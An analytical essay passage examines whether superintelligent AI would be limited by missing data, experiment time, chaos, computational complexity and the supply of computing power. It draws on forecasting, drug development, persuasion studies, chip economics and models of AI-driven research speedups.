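Suppose the first twelve flips are HTTHTTHTTHTT. With four heads and eight tails, the rule gives heads a 36% chance on the next flip. A person who notices that the same three results keep repeating will be nearly certain of heads. The person has the same data but is better at finding patterns. But if the coin is fair and the flips are independent, neither the rule nor a superintelligence can predict the next flip with better than 50% accuracy. Extra thinking improves predictions only while there is a pattern left to find, and nobody knows in advance how much pattern remains in the important open problems of science.

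Yudkowsky thinks a great deal can be learned from a little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, scientists decode a signal from space that arrives at one bit per second. After about five hours, the signal approximately repeats. They split it into groups of 32 bits, compare each group with its neighbours, and guess that it is a picture. Then they notice that neighbours differ less in one direction than in the other, which an ordinary flat picture would not explain. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, the lesson is that a large enough team could derive something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

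*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* investigates a bolder claim from the same story. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The three frames give three heights, which are just enough to calculate one acceleration but not to check whether it stays constant. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, while a pixel might cover a millimetre, a million times more. The frames therefore give no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. Yudkowsky's sentence could still be literally true, because a system can think of a theory without evidence for it, but the system would still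 have to find out whether the theory is right.

The history of the same theory is better evidence for him. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Physicists had this decisive clue for 56 years but lacked the idea to explain it, until Einstein accounted for the shift in 1915. Even so, Einstein's theory won wide acceptance only after astronomers travelled to observe an eclipse in 1919 and found that the Sun bends starlight by about the amount he had predicted.

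### Replacing, choosing and combining experiments

Computer simulations can replace some experiments. Kelly objects to relying on them because a simulation can run faster than the thing it imitates only by leaving something out, and because people have to check it against the real thing in real time. Both points are correct, but the omissions are often harmless. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring nearly everything about the Moon except its position, mass and motion. Simulation works well where people know the governing laws and which details matter. It works much less well for the human body, because biologists often don't know which details they can safely leave out.

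Where only a real experiment will do, the total time depends on how many rounds have to follow one another:

total time = number of successive rounds × length of one round

If a chemist has 1,000 compounds, exactly one of which works, and a test takes six months, testing them one at a time would take about 250 years on average. A laboratory with enough money could test all of them at once and finish in six months. If the compounds don't interfere with each other, the chemist could instead test a mixture of half of them, then half of whichever group contains the working compound, and so on, finishing in ten rounds, or five years, with very little equipment. A better understanding of the chemistry might also narrow the list to ten, which a small laboratory could test in a single round.

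Thinking can reduce the number of rounds and the cost of each, and money can pay for tests in parallel. But the six-month wait remains unless somebody finds an earlier sign of success, such as a change in the blood that reliably predicts the final result. Showing that the sign is reliable usually takes long studies of its own. **The number of rounds that must wait for earlier results sets the minimum time**, and it differs greatly between problems.

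### The argument from chaos

Some facts about the future may be impossible to predict, however many experiments anyone runs. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this claim on chaos theory. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in an observer's knowledge grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

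Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. After t days,

error = starting error × 2^(t/2)

The forecast is useful until the error reaches some fixed size. A more precise starting measurement delays that moment by

extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in precision)

A tenfold improvement therefore buys 2 × 3.32, or about 6.6 days.

| Improvement in the starting measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
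|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 19.9 |
| 1 million-fold | 39.9 |
| 10^15-fold | 99.7 |

The last row corresponds to locating a storm to within the width of an atom instead of within 100 kilometres. A superintelligence with such impossibly precise instruments could forecast the weather about 100 days further ahead.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because the doubling time is not constant. Errors about a large weather system may take days to double, but errors about a single thundercloud can double within an hour or so and then spread to larger and larger features. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that each refinement in observations extends the forecast by less than the one before, because finer observations track smaller features, whose errors grow faster.

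In a standard simplified model of turbulence, halving the size of the smallest feature that forecasters can observe buys 0.63 times as many days as the previous halving did. If the first halving buys 5 days, the next buys 3.1 and the one after that 2.0. Even infinitely many halvings add up to only

5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

This is close to the limit of about two weeks that many meteorologists accept. Halving the spacing between a simulation's grid points takes about eight times as much compute, because the grid then has twice as many points in each horizontal direction and the program must take twice as many time steps. Near the limit, doubling the compute barely extends how far ahead forecasts can reach.

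It is less clear how much this would restrain a superintelligence, because people often succeed without predicting particular events. A casino can forecast its annual profit quite well even though it can't forecast the next spin of the wheel. A pilot can correct for gusts without knowing when they will come. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a capable AI asked for a plan would choose one that doesn't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

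Heninger and Johnson accept that the averages of a chaotic system are often predictable, though not always, since some systems shift between quite different kinds of behaviour. They suggest that chaos in the human brain might make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods, but they call it an open question how much chaos affects the brain as a whole. By their argument, chaos firmly limits long-range forecasts of specific events, such as a storm on a given day, but it is much less of a limit on a system that can watch what happens and change its plans.

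### Mathematics

If missing facts are the constraint on progress, AI should advance fastest in fields where no facts are missing. Pure mathematics is the clearest case, because every provable answer follows from definitions and axioms that anyone can look up.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Around 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs, as the Xena Project noted in November, so a mathematician could confirm those results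 without a laboratory.

This is very strong evidence that thinking alone can produce a lot of new knowledge where the necessary facts are already available. AI has produced nothing comparable in biology, which gives Kelly some support. Missing experiments can't explain why the model made no reported progress on roughly 90% of the problems. Those problems were too hard for the model at that level of effort, and more attempts or more compute might have solved some of them.

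### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting needs facts about the world, but meteorologists have already collected an enormous number of them. For hurricanes, those records held more useful information than earlier methods could extract. Google DeepMind trained a model on past weather without any new discovery in physics. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by early September of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Its predictions of storms' strength were only about as good as the official ones.

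If forecast errors double every two days, forecasting one day further ahead with the same accuracy is equivalent to cutting the starting error by about 30%. That would normally take better satellites, aircraft and buoys, but here a better way of using old data produced the same benefit. Once trained, models of this kind also need far less compute per forecast than a conventional physics simulation.

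These results are consistent with the argument from chaos, because a five-day forecast lies well inside the two-week limit. Human methods had not reached that limit, and AI moved forecasts closer to it. The same argument implies that the gains will shrink as forecasts approach the limit, no matter how much developers spend on chips.

### Drug development

Medicine is the strongest case for the critics. In January 2020 Moderna, an American biotechnology company, settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Making and testing the vaccine took another eleven months, and regulators authorised it in December. Designing it instantly would therefore have saved only about two days.

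But eleven months was far less than the usual time for a vaccine, partly because companies and governments overlapped stages that normally follow one another. The main trial also had 30,000 volunteers. It ended when enough of them had fallen ill to compare the two groups, and the wait for that depends on

cases = people at risk × yearly rate of illness × years

If 15,000 people receive a dummy injection and 1% of them fall ill each year, the trial collects 150 cases in one year. With twice as many volunteers, or a disease twice as common, it would collect them in six months. But a larger trial does not speed up the detection of side effects that take years to develop.

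Ordinary drugs take longer. Suppose discovery and laboratory work take five years and human trials take seven. An AI system that did the first part instantly would cut the total from twelve years to seven, making the process only 1.7 times as fast. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and had the candidate by early 2021. It published the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients in 2025, with larger trials still to come.

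AI could help more by choosing better candidates. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If better predictions raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many approved drugs, though each trial would take just as long. So the critics are right about how long a patient must wait for a particular new drug, but less right about how many drugs a decade of trials could produce.

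### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think these are among a few areas with a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance determines so much of the outcome that trained people already do nearly as well as anyone could. In such areas AI has little room to pull ahead, however much compute it uses.

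AI has probably caught up with top human forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual one-off events.

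The human forecasts date from 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people as they performed in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and describes its results as more consistent with parity than with superiority. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for parity. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, counts both predictions among those that evidence has falsified or soon will, but the forecasting results do not support so strong a claim.

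Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) discusses how much forecasts could improve on those of the best people. A 2010 study had found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for American football and 6% for film revenues, which suggests that the rest is luck. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, while geopolitics is not designed that way. He compares the two using the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). Always guessing 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Good forecasters beat the 50% guess by 0.04 in the football data and by 0.13 on the mostly geopolitical questions of the site Metaculus.

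Alexander then makes three rough guesses at the limit by assuming that AI will improve on the best people by as much as earlier advances in forecasting or chess improved on what came before. If a good prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, his guesses imply that the best possible AI would give it 54% to 62% on average. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters, but by his figures even the best possible AI would still be very uncertain about most contested questions.

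### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

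Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI systems by about 13. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After this coaching they moved opinion by 9.7 points, still clearly less than the AI. No individual human's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

The AI's advantage came from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation predicted how persuasive each group was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The AI did not need to predict how a particular person would react, so chaos in the brain, if it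 matters at all, gave the participants little protection.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. They do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerned persuading people to act "against their own self-interest". Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice. Their essay had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. Giving up £1 is a smaller sacrifice. They also admitted that they didn't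 know how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience, and slow typing might be another. The experiment barred the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, a simple tool that a real campaign team would use.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. To have lasting influence, an AI system would probably have to keep talking to people, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

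Researchers therefore do not know whether AI can outdo skilled people at talking someone into serious self-harm or financial ruin. A direct experiment would be unethical, so they will have to rely on evidence from fraud and other real cases, which comes slowly and only after someone has been harmed.

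## Diminishing returns and the supply of computing power

Some problems remain unsolved because working out the answer takes too much computation, even when all the necessary facts are known. Critics who start from this point accept that computing power limits AI, but argue that adding more helps less and less, since each further gain requires several times as much as the one before. Developers can keep making such gains only while the supply of computing power keeps multiplying. The argument therefore depends on how steeply the requirements rise and how long chip makers, power companies and investors can keep up.

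### Problems that outgrow faster computers

Suppose a shopkeeper receives a payment that exactly covers some of her unpaid invoices, but she doesn't know which ones. The simplest way to find out is to try every combination. Each invoice is either part of the payment or not, so n invoices allow 2^n combinations, which is about a million for 20 invoices and a trillion for 40. Every extra invoice doubles the work. If she buys a computer a thousand times faster, she can handle only

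log₂(1,000) ≈ 10

more invoices in the same time.

*Computational complexity theory* studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The table shows the largest problem a computer can solve in a trillion steps and in a thousand times as many steps.

| Steps for n items | Example | Largest n in 10^12 steps | Largest n in 10^15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | adding up a list | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
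| n² | comparing every item with every other | 1 million | 32 million |
| 2^(n/2) | matching invoices by the halving method | 79 | 99 |
| 2^n | trying every combination of invoices | 39 | 49 |

The halving method, which dates from 1974, splits the invoices into two halves, lists every total each half can produce, and looks for a pair of totals, one from each half, that adds up to the payment. For 40 invoices, it needs two lists of about a million totals instead of a trillion combinations. This doubled the number of invoices a computer could handle, while a machine a thousand times faster added only ten. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that an OpenAI model found, includes an improvement that reduces the work to about 2^(0.49n) steps for n invoices. For 100 invoices, that roughly halves the work, ignoring constant factors.

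The invoice problem is *NP-hard*, as are finding the shortest delivery route and many kinds of timetabling. A fast method that always solved one of these problems exactly would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

### What a tenfold increase has bought

Few practical tasks are as unforgiving as trying every combination. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected historical records from five fields to see what computing power had achieved there. Performance rose by a roughly fixed amount each time computing power grew tenfold:

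performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase (b) | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

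US weather forecasting shows how much computing power it can take to improve accuracy. The error of the national weather service's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while its computing power grew by about 48% a year on average, or nearly eight tenfold increases over those 45 years.

Oil exploration also became harder over time. With a fixed amount of computing power, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as it used up the easier sites. The company therefore needed to increase its computing power about tenfold every three years to keep its success rate constant. This result comes from only one firm because the researchers had too little reliable data on three others.

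The column "variation explained" probably overstates the contribution of compute. Programmers improved their methods over the same decades, and a simple fit can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute when both grew together. Thompson and colleagues mention a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. Still, the 242 points are close to the Deep Blue team's estimate of 200 points for each tenfold increase in hardware speed.

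The returns in chess and Go also look smaller than they are, because the Elo scale is itself logarithmic. If one player is rated d points above another,

odds in favour of the stronger player = 10^(d/400)

A tenfold increase in computing power gives a lead of 242 points, which means odds of about 4 to 1, or an expected score of 80%. Three tenfold increases give a lead of 726 points and an expected score of 98.5%. The odds grow roughly as computing power raised to the power 0.6, so returns diminish but are far from negligible. Weather forecast error is measured in degrees, which is not a logarithmic scale like points, and a tenfold increase reduces the error by only a third of a degree.

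### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad uses these figures in a broader argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that AI systems able to improve themselves will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until they far surpass any human. In one example of extremely fast growth, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

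Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence, because fast growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The second is that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one.

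His next two reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. A single slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine tenths of a program's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times faster. Chips are also approaching physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

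Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, however, if research effort grows faster than difficulty. Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how the two can balance. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, although by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort. Those 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings, so the effort needed rose at each one by a factor of

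18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

The industry expanded its research by about 14% every two years, and each doubling kept taking about two years. If it had expanded research by 30% per doubling instead, each doubling would have taken about 12% less time than the one before. Starting from two years, the waiting times would be 2, 1.75, 1.54 and so on, and their total would never exceed about 16 years, however many doublings there were. In theory, growth would run away even though the problems kept getting harder, but a physical limit would stop it at some point.

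Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already allow for falling research productivity. He reasonably asks their advocates to show that research effort would keep growing to compensate through many rounds of improvement. The central question about AI that does AI research is whether AI systems could supply that effort themselves.

He is less convincing where he suggests that AI algorithms may already be close to the best possible, because by the estimates described earlier they have been improving threefold a year or more. His argument about intelligence and hardware also relies on Elo ratings, which turn a large increase in the odds of winning into a modest number of points.

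### Gwern's reply to the complexity argument

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thinks complexity theory gives almost no guidance about what AI could achieve. In *Complexity no Bar to AI* he responds to the writer Ramez Naam, who had argued that the difficulty of designing a mind rises much faster than the mind's intelligence. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, Naam calculated, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

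He reconstructs the general argument from premises such as these:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or harder.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

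Gwern replies to the first premise that proofs of hardness concern methods that must find the exact answer in every case, including the worst. For example, if the shopkeeper has 100 invoices, each under £10,000, they total less than £1 million, or 100 million pence. A program can go through the invoices one by one and mark every total it can reach, which takes at most about 10 billion simple steps. An ordinary laptop can do that in under a minute, while trying all 2^100 combinations would take longer than the age of the universe. The problem is hard only when the amounts have far more digits than those on real invoices.

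He also cites delivery routes as evidence against the second premise. Mathematicians have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem. Warehouse robots with poor vision can follow barcodes on the floor, and spies who can't break a cipher can steal the key.

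Gwern responds to the third premise by pointing out that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two agents may face the same growth in difficulty while one runs a thousand times faster because it has better code, specialized chips or more chips. This reply works well when the number of steps grows as n², since a thousandfold speedup then allows problems about 32 times larger. It is weak when the number of steps grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ, because the same speedup then allows only about ten more items.

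His replies to the last two premises are about competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that cuts the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes gains a lot in an industry with profit margins of a few percent. Small advantages also accumulate. The highest human chess rating ever is about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. With that lead, Komodo's expected score in one game is 94%. If it won each game with that probability, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

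Thompson and colleagues estimate that a lead of 476 points takes about a hundredfold increase in computing power. Although the returns diminish throughout, the best human would almost never win a match against a system with that lead. This is the strongest part of Gwern's case, and it matters for any fear that AI could outcompete people. The argument doesn't carry over to tasks without an opponent. An AI slightly better than its rivals at drug design will win contracts from them, but may be no closer to curing a given disease.

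### New proofs about hard problems

Gwern's point that an approximate answer is usually good enough has limits. A teacher might want to split a class into two groups so that as many feuding pairs as possible are separated. Tossing a coin for each pupil separates half the pairs on average, and a fast method guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible result. The manuscripts that OpenAI posted on October 6, 2026 include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that it also implies this kind of limit for a whole range of optimisation problems, where doing slightly better than one standard technique is as hard as finding the exact answer.

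Three mathematicians at MIT had posted a related result three weeks earlier, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). It concerns colouring a network so that no two neighbours share a colour. Even if three colours are enough, finding a valid colouring remains NP-hard when any fixed number of extra colours is allowed.

The new proofs rule out a fast method that gives good approximations in every possible case, which weakens Gwern's reply, but they don't show that an AI would often meet the hard cases. With 30 pupils, for example, a computer can try all 537 million splits in seconds. The same batch of OpenAI papers contains better approximations for some problems, such as combining overlapping pieces of text into the shortest possible string.

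Other recent results show that some assumed limits were wrong. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For decades the best methods took about n² steps, and many researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model, which lowers it to 1.9992. The saving is a factor of

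n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a billion numbers that is 1.017, so the new method saves under 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the method to halve the work, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the assumption that a basic kind of logic puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic also produced a proof, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than try every possibility only for puzzles with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far too many to fit in any computer.

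Gwern had listed overturned conjectures among the ways around complexity limits and ranked them least important in practice. These two cases support his ranking, since they are major discoveries about computation but make no practical difference to how much compute AI needs.

### Whether supply can keep growing

Thompson and colleagues point out that exponential growth in an input can make up for its diminishing returns. For decades, cheaper chips supplied much of that growth in computing power. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for ways of running models with fewer bits per number, thinks cheaper chips can no longer do so. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he accepts that scaling improves models but objects that many people treat computation as an abstract idea and forget that it happens in physical machines.

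As on Byrnes's graphics card, memory is the main obstacle, because fetching a number takes longer the further it has to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with fetching. Designers could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic units than its memory could supply with numbers. Dettmers thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can roughly quadruple a chip's speed, but few bits are left to remove. He expected better ways of connecting chips to run out by 2026 or 2027, and thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

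The claim in his title also depends on a strict definition of AGI. He counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and he thinks data for training robots is too expensive to collect. Someone who accepts everything he says about chips could still expect AI to outperform people at intellectual work.

Dan Fu replied a week later. He leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, which sells computing services for AI. According to the company's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and that finished models often run at less than 10%. He also argued that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so the effect of the newest chips had yet to appear.

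Fu is right that utilisation can improve, but this is another gain that engineers can make only once, and exponential growth in training compute would soon exceed it. Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% would triple the useful computation, which equals roughly nine months of growth when training compute grows 4.3-fold a year. Even perfect utilisation would equal little more than a year of growth.

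Recent data on chip sales can be used to check both men's claims. According to Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Spending is also rising. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would together raise their capital spending by 77% that year, to $725 billion.

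If the two figures are comparable, computing power per dollar rose by about

2.5 / 1.77 ≈ 1.4

times in a year. The comparison is rough, because the spending includes buildings and other equipment, and other companies buy chips too. It suggests that chips are still improving, contrary to Dettmers, but that more than half of the growth now comes from spending more money. That can't go on for long. Another four years of 77% growth would take the four companies' yearly spending to about $7 trillion, more than a fifth of the present American economy.

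Electricity sets another limit. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data center, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site that computed a hundred times as fast with the same kinds of chips would need nearly 95 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity demand. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, and companies can spread a training run over several sites or let it run longer.

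Dettmers was therefore too pessimistic about the first year after his essay, but his main economic point looks sound. Growth in computing power now depends heavily on budgets that can't keep multiplying. Training compute also can't grow 4.3-fold a year for long while the computing power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, unless developers devote an ever larger share of chips to training. A slowdown by the early 2030s seems likely, though a single year's spending is weak evidence of the exact date.

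### What a slowdown would do to progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's *time horizon* to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. An AI agent with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

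In the model, more training compute lengthens the horizon directly. More experiment compute lengthens it indirectly, by helping researchers find better methods. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the result is

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

with growth measured in logarithms. Here e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which methods eventually improve when experiment compute rises by 1%. The researchers estimate e at 0.454, and cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts r at about 0.95. A 1% rise in all research compute then lengthens the horizon by about 0.89%.

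| Growth of research compute per year | Growth of time horizon per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.4-fold | 6.8 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 10.3 months |
| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 13.6 months |

The first row is close to the historical trend. The second uses the growth rate from Epoch AI's chip figures, which may differ from the growth rate of any one company's research compute.

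Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending plans, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend suggests. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

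The evidence for the relationship between training compute and horizons is limited. The researchers checked it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but hardly in method. Horizons rose with compute in much the same way in both families, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to a slight bend in the curve, and there are too few models to confirm the bend or rule it out.

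The model's formula counts experiment compute as well as training compute, so Anthropic's fairly small training runs in 2026 don't refute it on their own. A better objection is that the simple version of the model assumes the two grow together, which evidently isn't always true.

The main model's most important assumption is that more or better researchers would not speed up progress unless they also had more compute. Including human research labour, which the main model leaves out, changes the result only slightly. Halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing as it did at OpenAI, by about 60% a year. Millions of AI researchers running on existing chips would be a far larger increase, and if they could find better methods without many more experiments, most of the predicted delay could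 disappear.

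## Computing power as a bottleneck when AI does AI research

If a model could do an AI researcher's job, its developer could run as many copies as its chips allow and have them look for better training methods. Better methods would produce a more capable model on the same chips, and that model would do more and better research. If each round took less time than the one before, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates without additional hardware. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes this as several years of AI progress compressed into one, and says experts disagree wildly about whether it would happen.

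Sceptics answer that AI research is an experimental science. Researchers can't tell from first principles whether a new training method works, so they have to test it, which takes chips. A million automated researchers could propose ideas and write code very quickly, but even if each experiment used as little computing power as possible, they would still have to wait for results. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would need more experiments than the last. With a fixed number of chips, progress would jump at first and then slow down.

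### A ceiling on speed

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace at which AI methods improve, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much each input matters, and the examples below use 0.5. The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. It is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution:

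σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarcer input caps the output. Take ρ = −0.4 and hold compute at 1. As labour grows, L^−0.4 shrinks towards zero, so the bracket shrinks towards 0.5. The pace therefore approaches

0.5^(1/−0.4) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

and never exceeds it, however many researchers there are and however clever they become. With ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
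|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The lower four rows give similar results with ten times the labour but very different results with a million times. The ceiling limits the speed of progress, not how capable AI can eventually become. Even at ρ = −0.4, a year could bring more than five years of progress at today's pace, until harder problems slowed it down.

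### Epoch AI's objection and Davidson's replies

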